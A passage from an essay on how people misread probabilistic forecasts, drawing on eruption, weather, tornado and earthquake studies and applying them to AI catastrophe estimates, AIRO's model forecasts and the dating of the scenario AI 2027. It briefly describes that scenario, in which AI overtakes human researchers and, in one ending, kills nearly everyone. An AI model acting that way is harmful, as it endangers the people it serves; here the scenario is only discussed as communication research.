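Doyle, Johnston and colleagues (2011), in *The Communication of Uncertain Scientific Advice During Natural Hazard Events*, surveyed 179 people, about half of them scientists and most of the rest in emergency management or related work. In one question, volcanologists gave a 68–88% chance of an explosive eruption in the next ten years. Participants rated the likelihood of an eruption this year, in year 10 and in several other years, on a seven-step scale from "extremely unlikely" to "virtually certain".

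Of the 74 people who gave complete answers to this wording, 23 rated year 10 as more likely than year 1, six rated it as less likely, and 45 rated the two years equally. Another group read the same forecast with "within the next 10 years" in place of "in". In that group, 16 rated year 10 as more likely, eight rated year 1 as more likely, and 48 rated the years equally. The gap between 16 and eight is small enough to be chance. Using "within" may therefore reduce people's tendency to expect the danger later, but this is a preliminary result from a single question.

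Most participants seem to have applied the ten-year chance to each single year, a larger error that comparing the years doesn't reveal. If the volcano is equally likely to erupt in every year, a 78% chance over ten years is about 14% a year, because an 86% chance of no eruption each year gives a 22% chance of none in ten years (0.86¹⁰ ≈ 0.22). The study took its scale from the climate panel's definitions, under which 14% is "unlikely". But 58% of the "in" group and 65% of the "within" group rated an eruption in year 1 as "likely" or more.

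Later work again found that people judged events more likely towards the end of the window, with some variation. McClure, Doyle and Velluppillai (2015), in *A tale of two cities*, gave expert forecasts to 102 people in Wellington, New Zealand, and 98 in Christchurch. People in Wellington judged an earthquake more likely towards the end of a 50-year window. In Christchurch, which had recently had a disastrous earthquake, estimates for a large aftershock rose at first and then leveled off. Aftershocks become less frequent with time, so that rise was also in the wrong direction.

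It's less clear that the mistake does harm. The same participants said they were about equally likely to prepare at any point in the window, even when they thought the danger would grow. But Doyle and colleagues worried that emergency managers who see today's risk as low might act too late. In *Interpretations of aftershock advice and probabilities after the 2013 Cook Strait earthquakes*, Doyle, McClure and colleagues (2020) later tested whether an "anchoring" statement about time would stop people discounting today's risk.

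Listeners could treat AI risk numbers in the same way. A listener who hears Evan Hubinger's ">10% within the next decade" may picture something in the mid-2030s, although Hubinger's wording contains the safer "within". The error could be larger with a deadline like 2100. AIRO's launch figures give a 12.3% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by then, which is easy to file under the distant future. Subtracting the earlier deadlines gives a different picture:

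| Period | Chance of catastrophe in the period | Average chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 to 2030 | 0.47% | 0.11% |
| 2031 to 2050 | about 5.5% | 0.28% |
| 2051 to 2100 | about 6.3% | 0.13% |

Almost half of the risk up to 2100 falls before the end of 2050, and the most dangerous years are the 2030s and 2040s. A child born in 2026 would be between four and 24 years old then. The risk figures are approximate because each deadline has its own median of the four models.

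### Three headlines from one timeline

Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability spread over time in the same way, but headlines usually have room for only one year. In an invented example, a forecaster publishes a timeline for human-level AI on January 1, 2027, giving a 20% chance that it arrives by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2032 and 80% by the end of 2045. The remaining 20% covers every later year and the possibility that it never arrives.

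To find the most likely year, readers also need the chance for each year separately. Here is one set of chances that fits the three published numbers:

| Year of arrival | Chance | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 12% | 20% |
| 2029 | 10% | 30% |
| 2030 | 8% | 38% |
| 2031 | 7% | 45% |
| 2032 | 5% | 50% |
| 2033–2045 | 30%, or about 2.3% a year | 80% |
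| Later or never | 20% | 100% |

A newspaper could report this forecast as "Human-level AI most likely to arrive in 2028", as "Even odds of human-level AI by 2032", or as "One-in-five chance that human-level AI is still missing in 2045". All three are accurate, but the first sounds like an emergency and the third sounds like something readers can ignore.

The first headline is the easiest to misunderstand. 2028 is the most likely year for AI to arrive, but the forecaster gives it only a 12% chance. This headline is also the least stable of the three. If the forecaster moved three points from 2028 to 2027, the most likely year would become 2027, but the published 20%, 50% and 80% figures would stay the same. A reader who sees only those figures can't work out the most likely year.

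The most likely year often comes well before the median, the year by which the chance reaches 50%. If the volcano has a 14% chance of erupting in any year, its *first* eruption is most likely to come in year 1, because it can come in year 2 only if there was none in year 1. But the chance that it has erupted doesn't pass 50% until year 5. The same applies to the first arrival of a technology. Even if a forecaster thinks it has the same chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't yet arrived, the most likely date is next year. People who imagine the event towards the end of the window are therefore picking the least likely years.

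Averages add to the confusion because, unlike the most likely year and the median, they depend on the date the forecaster picks for the tail. If the last 20% of the invented forecast arrived in 2060, the average date would be about 2038. If it arrived in 2100, the average would be about 2046. If the tail included "never", there would be no average. A year described only as "expected" could mean any of the three, which in this example would be 2028 (most likely), 2032 (median) and 2038 or later (average).

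Publishing the range doesn't solve the problem. The span from the 20% point to the 80% point contains 60% of the forecaster's probability, a little less than the two-thirds in the official hurricane cone. Readers who treat its ends as limits will conclude that AI can't come before the end of 2028 or after the end of 2045, but by the forecaster's own numbers they have a 40% chance of being wrong. If the forecaster marks the median inside the range, readers may focus on it as they do on the line down the middle of a hurricane cone. People with plans for 2030 may then feel as safe as people in Charlotte County did when the line ran over Tampa.

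### A title with a year in it

People have already misread the date in one AI forecast. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over the work of AI researchers during 2027 and becomes vastly more capable than people by the end of that year. People who know only the title will naturally take it as a prediction that this will happen in 2027.

The date in *AI 2027* was meant loosely. Scott Alexander, a co-author, explained at the launch that the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median of 2027 when the project began and 2028 by publication. The team kept the story in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and changing it would have been a nuisance. The other authors had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that events would probably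 move more slowly, with about one chance in five that they would move as fast or faster.

The year in the title was therefore one author's most likely year. It was a year earlier than that author's median, and earlier still than most colleagues' medians. The explanation was available, as the cone had been in 2004, but people repeat a title far more often than its explanation. The group has since revised its dates more than once without changing the title.

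People can also easily confuse the two kinds of year when they check the forecast. If 2027 ends without such an AI, critics will probably say that *AI 2027* was wrong, although a forecaster with a median of 2028 gave that outcome a chance of about half or more. If it does arrive in 2027, admirers will probably credit all the authors with a precise prediction that most of them didn't make. Readers would learn little from either verdict about how well the authors spread their probabilities over the years.

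The title "AI 2027" can also mislead readers about the disaster. The story has two endings, one in which AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 and one in which people survive. A reader who remembers 2027 as the date of the end of the world has placed the disaster three years too early and forgotten the second ending.

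## Whether stating uncertainty costs the forecaster trust

Forecasters could prevent some of these misreadings by saying more about how unsure they are, but many worry that the public would then trust them less. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain can look evasive, since neither a wet day nor a dry one proves the forecast wrong. But the forecaster can also look honest, because people know the weather is uncertain.

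*What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* explains that admitting uncertainty may make a source seem both more honest and less competent to the same person. Johnson and Slovic found that 66% of participants in their study thought a source was more honest when it discussed the uncertainty in its numbers, but they concluded that this impression of honesty didn't seem to make up for doubts about competence.

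### Salting the roads

Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc tested whether stating uncertainty reduces trust in weather forecasts and published the results in 2012. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes the experiments in detail. In the main experiment, 304 students each played the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. On each of 120 winter days, they saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature, then chose either to pay $1,000 to salt the roads or to pay nothing and risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Students who managed their budgets well won a few real dollars. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how much they trusted the forecasts to help them decide.

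Everyone saw the temperature, and three of the four groups saw something more:

| What the forecast contained | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Temperature only | 2.14 |
| Temperature and a computer's advice on whether to salt | 2.21 |
| Temperature and a percentage, such as "a 20% chance" of freezing | 2.58 |
| Temperature and a frequency, such as "20 out of 100 days like this" | 2.82 |

Students who saw the chance of freezing trusted the forecasts more than those who saw only a temperature, so stating that chance didn't seem evasive to them.

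Joslyn and LeClerc also varied how wrong the forecasts were. On half of the days the forecast missed the actual temperature by about 3°F on average, and on the other half by twice as much. Giving people the odds raised their trust, but when the forecasts got worse, trust fell by about as much in every group.

The odds did protect decisions. LeClerc compared forecasts for which salting was the right choice at both levels of accuracy. Students who saw the odds salted 64% of the time when the forecasts were good and 72% when they were poor. Among the other students, the rate fell from 63% to 58%. A freeze is more likely after a forecast of 35°F if forecasts are often far off, and only the students who saw the odds could tell that the danger had grown.

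All of these results come from the 150 students who had the better forecasts first. Among the 134 who started with the poor ones, the odds made no significant difference to trust or decisions. Those students also rated the better forecasts lower when they got them (2.36, compared with 2.86 from students who had seen them first). A forecaster who starts badly may gain little trust by stating the odds.

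The students learned every night whether the forecast had been right, and they were rating how useful the forecast was more than how honest the forecaster was. People who hear an AI risk number don't get that feedback, so the experiment is more relevant to forecasts of AI progress over the next few months than to estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2050.

### Ranges and vague caveats

A chance of freezing describes an uncertain event, but forecasters can also be unsure of the number itself, which they can express with a range or in words. To test whether doing so reduces trust, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran four online experiments with 4,249 people and then a test on a news website, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*.

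In the first experiment, people read a short text with a number in it, such as the 1,484,000 people out of work in the UK in the spring of 2017. One group saw only the number, and another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. The rest read that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate" and that it could be somewhat higher or lower. Here are their average ratings on a seven-point scale:

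| | Number alone | Number and range | Number and vague caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range had no significant effect on trust in the number or in the source, while the caveat reduced both. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled the four experiments, the caveat lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread) and trust in the source by 0.21. The range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 and barely changed trust in the source.

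In another experiment, even a wide range barely reduced trust. People who read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000, trusted the number almost as much as when they saw no range. They trusted it less when the researchers left out the 116,000 and gave only the two ends. Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% takes this less trusted form, a range with no best estimate.

Softer wording did not reduce trust, but people who read "an estimated 116,000" thought the figure just as certain as people who read "116,000". Someone who says "about 10%" to sound cautious about AI is probably not conveying any caution.

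In the news test, readers of a live BBC News article on October 15, 2019, saw one of three versions of the unemployment rate: 3.9%, "an estimated 3.9%", or the estimate with a range from 3.7% to 4.1%. Among the 1,531 who answered a short survey, those shown the range found the number less certain than other readers did, but they trusted it, the statisticians and the journalist just as much. Readers already trusted the statisticians a lot, at 5.28 out of 7, which is more than most people in the AI debate could expect.

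Someone could in principle establish the true unemployment rate, whereas AI risk numbers are about the future. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) studied both kinds of number in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. In spring 2020, they told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" may have slightly reduced trust in the number but didn't affect trust in its source. A vague caveat could reduce both. In a second study, 2,309 people in the UK saw either current or projected deaths, and adding a range made little difference to trust for either. However, Kerr and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a range for future COVID-19 deaths lowered people's trust in scientists.

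The most recent summary, *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source, which suggests that the average effect is close to zero. Individually, 23 of the 28 studies had found no effect. Only seven had no major design flaw, but those gave the same result. Most of the studies used invented speakers, so they are weak evidence of how people react when the speaker is famous or has something to sell.

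Admitting uncertainty early may also preserve some trust if the forecaster turns out to be wrong. In *When evidence changes*, by Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 800 people read an invented announcement by a health authority that a new vaccine had no link to heart inflammation. When the evidence later changed, the authority lost less trust if it had communicated uncertainty at the start. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a similar result by Batteux and others. Trust in a government representative fell after a vaccine proved less effective than promised, but it fell less among people who had first heard an uncertain message. This seems to conflict with the road-salting experiment, where stating the odds didn't soften the fall in trust. The results may differ because the vaccine announcements changed only once, while the students saw the forecasts miss night after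 night.

### Three ways of not knowing

Listeners may conclude that experts don't know the answer when one forecaster gives a range, when several experts contradict each other, or when an expert admits to having no good answer. Researchers have found that these three messages have different effects.

In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, Gustafson and Rice (2020) reviewed 48 experiments and found that most of the harmful effects, such as lower credibility, came from experiments that presented uncertainty as disagreement among scientists. Presenting it this way never had a positive effect, while giving ranges or probabilities had positive effects or none.

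The cleanest comparison comes from an experiment by Zhu, Shou and colleagues (2025), in *Conflictive Uncertainty*, in which 100 adults in the US and the UK read two bloggers' estimates of, for example, the chance that a stock would rise. Some participants saw both bloggers give a range of 30% to 70%, while others saw one blogger say 30% and the other say 70%. The spread of possibilities was much the same, but people found the bloggers who contradicted each other less credible. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes a similar result for medical research. People trusted the sources less when half of the experts said there was a link between aluminum and Alzheimer's disease and half denied it than when all of the experts agreed that the matter was uncertain.

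The effect of disagreement is often small, though. Gustafson and Rice (2019), in *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics*, had 2,247 Americans read about climate change, genetically modified food or dangerous machinery. Disagreement had a small negative effect for climate change and none for modified food. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) covered 43 articles and found that disagreement slightly worsened people's attitudes to the subject but had no significant effect on credibility. The same was true of ranges and other numerical uncertainty. This is less favorable to ranges than the 2020 review was, although the result for attitudes came from only three studies.

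The effect of admitting ignorance is harder to judge because speakers can do it in different ways. In Guo and colleagues' analysis, messages that pointed out a gap in scientific knowledge, such as whether a drug works, slightly raised credibility (by 0.09 standard deviations). The vague caveats in the experiments by van der Bles and Kerr lowered it. Perhaps this is because naming a gap tells listeners something about the subject, while adding that a number could be higher or lower only weakens the number. Naming a gap doesn't always help, though. Kerr and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people trusted a speaker less for saying that nobody was sure how effective a flu vaccine would be.

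AI risk numbers reach the public with all three messages mixed together:

| What listeners hear | Example from AI | Effect on trust in experiments |
|---|---|---|
| One person gives a range | Hinton's 10–20% | Little or none for the source, a slight fall for the number |
| Experts contradict each other | Yampolskiy's 99% and LeCun's near-zero | Lower credibility in direct comparisons, though often a small effect |
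| An expert attaches a vague caveat to a number | Hinton's remark that such estimates are "a wild guess" | Lower trust in the number, sometimes in the source too |
| An expert names what nobody knows | There are no past AI catastrophes to count | Slightly higher credibility on average, but mixed |

The last column comes entirely from subjects other than AI. The AI examples are also more extreme than those in the experiments, where the experts differed by 40 percentage points rather than 99. Someone who hears Yampolskiy and LeCun on the same evening may conclude that one of them is incompetent or that nobody in the field knows anything.

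Experts who want to keep the public's trust would therefore do better to publish a joint range than to argue over separate numbers, but this is honest only if they agree on the range. A group whose members privately believe 0.1% and 25% could announce "between 0.1% and 25%", but every member would think most of that range wrong. Experts who disagree would probably do better to explain why. Kause and colleagues found that people understood uncertain climate findings better when they were told the reason for the uncertainty. Part of the reason AI experts disagree is the split that Field found between those who see AI as a tool and those who see it as an agent.

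Listeners' existing beliefs may also matter. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, expected people to trust a source less for stating uncertainty when the evidence agrees with what they already think. Someone who is sure AI is dangerous might therefore dislike hearing a worried scientist add "but I could be wrong". However, van der Bles and colleagues found that people's views on immigration didn't change how they reacted to a range around migration figures.

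### The wet bias

Listeners also ask what the forecaster stands to gain. A well-measured example from weather forecasting is the "wet bias", the habit among some commercial forecasters of overstating the chance of rain. According to The Daily Omnivore's short, informal *wet bias* (2014), The Weather Channel admitted to doing this for low chances, so that it might report a 5% chance as 20%, and some local stations reported chances as low as 70% as a certainty. Bickel and Kim provide firmer evidence. They studied roughly 169,000 of The Weather Channel's forecasts and found a bias towards rain, especially in the warm months.

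The usual explanation for exaggerating the chance of rain is that viewers forgive an unexpected dry day much more readily than unexpected rain. LeClerc notes that forecasters who give no odds also prefer a false alarm to a miss, because people regard a miss as more serious. Exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected Brier score, but viewers don't compute these scores. A forecaster who believes the chance is 5% and announces 5% can expect a score of 0.0475, while announcing 20% raises it to 0.07, which is almost 50% worse.

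The Weather Channel also distorted its forecasts by artificially avoiding 50%, according to Bickel and colleagues. They don't say why in their summary, but a 50% forecast sounds a lot like "we don't know", and a broadcaster might reasonably fear that viewers would take it as an admission of failure.

Neither study measured whether the network's bias made viewers trust it less. Exaggeration can still reduce a forecast's effect, because according to LeClerc there is evidence that people may "decode" forecasts, mentally lowering the number if they believe forecasters exaggerate. A viewer who knows that the network's 20% usually means 5% can get back to roughly the right answer, but will underestimate the chance of rain if they also lower an unexaggerated 20% from the National Weather Service.

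### Marketing or understatement

People also suspect AI companies of distorting their risk numbers, but they disagree about the direction. Some critics say the companies publicize danger as marketing, because investors will want a share of a product powerful enough to end civilization. Some Americans tell pollsters the warnings are a stunt of this kind. Other critics say the companies understate the danger, because a frank estimate would invite regulation and lawsuits.

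Both incentives exist and may affect the same company at once. An executive who wants to impress investors gains from sounding alarmed about future models, and one who wants to release a model next week gains from sounding calm about that model. So a company could overstate the danger of future models while understating the danger of the one it is about to release.

Listeners adjust the same number in opposite directions depending on what they suspect. Someone who suspects marketing might take Dario Amodei's 25% to mean 5%, while someone who suspects understatement might take it to mean 50%. (The 5% and 50% are invented.) Bickel and Kim could check The Weather Channel's forecasts against rainfall records to see whether they ran too high or too low. AI catastrophe has no such record, so listeners can keep whichever suspicion they started with.

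Suspicion could also explain part of the harm done by disagreement. Zhu and colleagues suggest that when sources conflict, people start to suspect bias or hidden interests as well as incompetence. In one of their experiments, contradictory information reduced people's willingness to choose an option by less when the researchers counteracted the sources' loss of credibility. This suggests having people without a stake in AI companies make the forecasts, and publishing who pays them. That wouldn't satisfy everyone, because safety researchers raise money by pointing to the danger, and a critic could accuse them of a wet bias too.

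### Trusting a forecast made by AI

No known study has measured how much the public trusts catastrophe forecasts made by AI models, such as those in AIRO. The Forecasting Research Institute cites the models' accuracy on other questions in their favor. That accuracy is a reason to trust the forecasts to some degree, but it doesn't show whether people do.

The closest evidence comes from the road-salting game. One group of students read that an advanced weather modeling system had weighed the forecast, the uncertainty and the costs. Each day the system told them whether to salt, and its advice was the best available given the odds. These students trusted the forecasts no more than students who saw only a temperature, and they made no better decisions. The comparison is loose, because the system gave advice without showing the odds, whereas AIRO publishes odds and gives no advice. But it suggests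 that people won't trust a number just because a sophisticated machine produced it.

LeClerc also notes that people lose trust in automated systems that make mistakes. AIRO's readers can't see whether its models are wrong about 2050, so they will probably judge by what they can see, including everyday errors by the same companies' chatbots, such as recommending a restaurant that doesn't exist. A reader who has just seen such an error may not care how well the chatbot did on a forecasting test.

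AIRO's readers may also be unsure which kind of uncertainty they are looking at. The models' forecasts for 2050 run from 1.5% to 7.5%, a fivefold difference. Readers will see a range if they think of AIRO as one forecaster, and a disagreement if they think of it as four experts. In experiments, giving a range reduces trust only slightly. The Institute could test this by showing people the same four numbers under both descriptions.

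At launch, all four models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so readers who distrust what those companies say about AI risk have an obvious reason to distrust their models' forecasts too. An experiment could show people one forecast, such as a 6% chance of catastrophe by 2050, and attribute it at random to a panel of academics, an AI company's chief executive or an AI model. It would be worth asking about honesty and competence separately, because people might well consider the model more competent than the executive and still question its motives.

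## What repetition, false alarms and changed forecasts do

People who hear forecasts repeatedly can also judge them by what happens afterwards. Decades of rain forecasts did little to teach the public what the percentage refers to, but they give anyone who pays attention a good idea of whether to rely on the forecaster. People get very little such feedback on AI risk numbers, and they may misinterpret what they get.

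### A hundred days and five quiet years

If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on 100 separate days and the percentage is right, about 30 of those days will be wet. Chance typically shifts the count by roughly 4.6 days (√(100 × 0.3 × 0.7)), so anything from 21 to 39 wet days is unremarkable. If it rains on 50 of them, the 30% was almost certainly too low. The Philadelphia forecasters of the 1960s said 30% about 67 times in two years at a single forecast range, so a careful resident could have run this test in three years.

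Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe per decade, another gives 1%, and five years pass without one. If the risk is spread evenly over time, the first forecaster gave this outcome a chance of √0.90, or 94.9%, and the second gave it √0.99, or 99.5%. The ratio of these chances, called the likelihood ratio, is √(0.90/0.99), or about 0.95. Someone who initially found the two forecasts equally believable should now give the 10% forecast a 49% chance of being the right one. At this rate, it would take more than 300 years without a catastrophe to favor the 1% forecast by 20 to 1.

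Publishing a number every week, as the Forecasting Research Institute does with AIRO, doesn't let readers judge its accuracy any sooner. But each year without the predicted event counts against a forecaster who gave it a high chance and a short deadline. If Nikola Jurkovic's 50% by 2030 and AIRO's 0.47% referred to the same event, and it hadn't happened by the end of 2030, the odds favoring Jurkovic's number over AIRO's would halve. Most published numbers are much lower or have later deadlines, so a year without the event counts less against them.

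Listeners may skip this arithmetic and treat each quiet year as a false alarm, concluding after five that the forecaster has been wrong five times. LeClerc cites evidence that people judge a rare event less likely when they learn about it from experience than when they read the odds. Most people's experience is that the event doesn't happen. If a disaster has a 1% chance each year, nine people in ten will go through a decade without seeing it, and they will have learned almost nothing about whether the 1% was right.

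### Crying wolf over icy roads

Weather researchers have argued for decades about whether people respond less to warnings after false alarms, which they call the "cry wolf" effect. LeClerc and Joslyn tested this in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015) with the road-salting game, this time with a $5,000 penalty for failing to salt before a freeze. A computer advised students when to salt, and the researchers varied how cautious its advice was.

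The cheapest policy was to salt whenever the chance of freezing reached 20%, because salting cost a fifth of the penalty. One group's computer followed this rule. The others gave advice at 10%, which produced more false alarms, or held back until 30% or 40%, which produced fewer. In each case half of the students also saw the chance of freezing. LeClerc gives the results for 354 students over 60 nights, 18 of which froze:

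| Computer advised salting at | Nights with advice | False alarms | Freezes without advice | Trust (1–6), advice alone | Trust (1–6), advice and odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 56 | 38 | 0 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% or more | 45 | 29 | 2 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% or more | 30 | 18 | 6 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% or more | 15 | 8 | 11 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

Trust was lowest where false alarms were most common. But fewer false alarms meant more missed freezes. Students said they trusted the 40% computer slightly more than the 20% computer, but they followed its advice less. LeClerc and Joslyn called this the first evidence from a controlled experiment of a cry wolf effect in weather decisions and described the effect as moderate, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*.

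Giving the odds helped much more than cutting false alarms. With the 20% computer, students who saw only its advice had expected costs of $1,050 a night, compared with $991 for those who also saw the odds and $920 for the best possible choices. Without the odds, costs, trust and compliance did not differ significantly between the 20% and 30% computers.

For every student, the computer's advice to salt was wrong more often than right, so the experiment can't show how students would treat a computer that rarely raised false alarms. It does suggest that giving a probability reduces the damage false alarms do. A student who reads "20% chance of freezing" has less reason to feel misled when it doesn't freeze than one who was simply told to salt.

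### Tornado sirens

About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms, which makes them a good place to look for the effect outside the laboratory. The strongest result comes from casualty records. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that, other things being equal, expected deaths were 12–29% higher and injuries 14–32% higher in areas where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. These are large effects, but the records don't include how people responded to warnings, so they can't show that the victims had ignored one.

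Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people within a month of a tornado warning what they had done. In counties with more false alarms, people were less likely to take shelter or do anything else to protect themselves. Yet respondents had little idea how common false alarms were. About 65% rated their frequency 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("very frequent"), and the ratings had no reliable connection with the county's record once other factors were taken into account. Trainor and colleagues urged caution about the result. Some other difference between the counties may explain part of it, since it is hard to see how false alarms could discourage people who haven't noticed them.

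*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) used four later surveys of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found no such link. A county's false-alarm record didn't predict whether its residents protected themselves. People who *thought* false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act. The paper also cites LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment as evidence against a cry wolf effect, although LeClerc and Joslyn reported one. Both readings have some basis, because the effect appeared across the whole range of false-alarm rates but not between the 20% and 30% computers.

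The evidence on hurricanes is more reassuring. According to LeClerc, most people who evacuate unnecessarily say or show that they would do so again. False alarms probably do some harm, at least for tornadoes, but how much is unsettled, and the public doesn't simply stop listening to warnings after a few of them.

People mean different things by a false alarm. The largest group in Trainor and colleagues' survey described a reasonable warning that didn't come true, such as one for a funnel cloud that never touched down. Another 35% described a warning without good cause, and some of this group blamed the forecasters or accused them of lying. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) examines how both kinds of error affect trust, and Lim and colleagues report that each kind lowered trust in the National Weather Service and people's stated willingness to respond.

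A forecast of a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe differs from a tornado warning, and a decade without a catastrophe wouldn't make it a false alarm. But people often see the number in a headline such as "AI could kill us all by 2030", which reads much more like a warning. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, some of them may well join the 35% who think someone raised the alarm without good cause, especially if they already suspected AI companies of using the risk as marketing.

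### Changing the forecast

Forecasters also fear losing trust when they change a forecast. *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2020) describes how this fear can delay an update. In October 2016, forecasters warned western Washington State of historic winds on the coming Saturday. By late Friday the chance of an extreme storm was falling, but they didn't immediately soften the public forecast. Saturday was windy but not extreme, and critics across the country called the forecast a gross exaggeration.

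Burgeno and Joslyn then tested which costs more trust, a changed forecast or a wrong one. In three experiments with 683 students in all, participants advised schools on whether to close for snow on Wednesday. They saw one forecast on Monday and another on Tuesday, gave their advice, and learned how much snow fell. Half of the time the two forecasts differed, and half of the time Tuesday's forecast turned out to be wrong. The students rated their trust from 1 to 6 after seeing the outcome:

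| Forecast | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed the same | 3.21 | 3.32 | 3.40 |
| Changed | 3.07 | 3.12 | 3.05 |
| Turned out right | 3.35 | 3.42 | 3.45 |
| Turned out wrong | 2.93 | 3.03 | 3.00 |
| Changed, and turned out right | 3.25 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Stayed the same, and turned out wrong | 2.96 | 3.10 | 3.11 |

Changing the forecast cost some trust, but being wrong cost more. The last two rows show the choice that forecasters face when new data arrive, and in the first two experiments students clearly preferred the forecaster who changed and was right. (The difference in the third was too small to be reliable.)

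The students relied mostly on the newer forecast, but they expected a wider range of possible snowfall when the two forecasts differed. In the second experiment, when Tuesday's forecast was a fairly safe four inches, they closed schools 23% of the time if Monday's forecast had been different and 9% of the time if it had been the same.

In a later paper, *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust*, Burgeno and Joslyn (2023) replaced the invented numbers with forecasts based on a real snowstorm in the eastern United States in February 2017. Some of these forecasts changed by as much as eight inches. Larger changes slightly raised trust among the 398 students in the experiment. The increase was bigger for those who also saw the chance of six inches or more of snow. Burgeno and Joslyn had predicted that larger changes would lower trust, and suggest that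 the changes alerted people to uncertainty they would want to know about.

These experiments measured students' confidence in the forecast's quality, based on its record, not their belief in the forecaster's good intentions. The students also learned within moments whether the change had improved the forecast. When someone raises a p(doom) from 10% to 20%, the audience never learns whether the new number is better, so people can judge only the change itself.

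### Why 30% and rising feels different

People mostly expect a forecast that has changed to keep moving in the same direction. Hohle and Teigen (2015), in *Forecasting forecasts*, told 62 Norwegian students about a fictional climate scientist who had put the chance of about 3°C of warming by 2100 at 70%. Some students read that the scientist's earlier figure had been 60%, and others that it had been 80%. When asked what the scientist would say in ten years, the first group guessed 75% on average and the second 62%. Only a small minority expected the figure to stay the same. A second experiment, with 243 Americans, gave much the same result, even when the forecast came from a computer.

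Expecting a forecast to rise again because it has risen before is an understandable mistake. A forecaster who expects to raise the number next month should raise it now. Suppose today's forecast for an event is 10%, and one piece of news is due next month. If the news has a 50% chance of moving the forecast to 20%, it must also have a 50% chance of moving it to zero, because the average of the possible future forecasts has to equal today's. The 10% already reflects the evidence behind past increases, so they give no reason to expect another.

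The direction of change also affects how close an event feels. In *How Changing Predictions Affect Our Decision-Making*, published in Collins, the psychologists Sam Maglio and Evan Polman describe telling 76 people on a university campus that scientists now gave barn swallows a 30% chance of extinction by 2050. People told that the estimate had risen to 30% felt the extinction was about 11% closer than people told it hadn't changed, and 36% closer than people told it had fallen to 30%. By these figures the fall had about twice as much effect as the rise, though the comparison is rough because each group was small. Maglio and Polman found similar results for subjects as different as hockey and male birth control pills.

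It is less clear whether a rising number worries people more. Hohle and Teigen asked 78 students to rank how worried residents below three mountains would be, all with a "moderate" landslide risk. About two-thirds thought that people whose risk had risen from low would be more worried than people whose risk had fallen from high. But the students were guessing about others, and the task forced them to choose an order. In another experiment, Americans imagined living in a city where the earthquake risk had risen from 20% to 35%, stayed at 40%, or fallen from 60% to 45%. Those who read about only one city were about equally worried in all three cases. Those who read about all three worried least about the city where the risk had risen to 35%, so the level mattered more than the trend when they could compare.

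People seem less likely to expect a forecast to keep moving in the same direction when they see more of its history. Hohle and Teigen (2019), in *When probabilities change*, found that people no longer expected a continued rise when they saw 70%, then 60%, then 70% again. Hohle and Teigen also found that if the event then happened, people judged a forecaster who had lowered the forecast from 50% to 40% less accurate than one who had only ever said 40%.

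This applies quite directly to a weekly number. A news story that compares AIRO's latest figure with the previous one gives readers two points, which people read as a trend. A chart of a year's ups and downs probably would not give that impression. A forecaster who privately concludes that the risk has fallen also has a reason not to say so, because lowering the number looks worse than never having raised it.

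### Japan's thirty-year earthquake number

Japan has the closest thing to a long-running public number for a rare catastrophe. A government committee publishes the chance of a magnitude 8–9 earthquake within 30 years along the Nankai Trough, an undersea trench off the Pacific coast. The last one struck in 1946. The Watchers (2025) lists the earlier figures, and Science Japan's *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025) gives the latest:

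| Year | Chance of a megaquake within 30 years |
|---|---|
| 2013 | 60–70% |
| 2014 | 70% |
| 2018 | 70–80% |
| January 2025 | about 80% |
| September 2025 | about 60–90% or higher, with 20–50% listed beside it |

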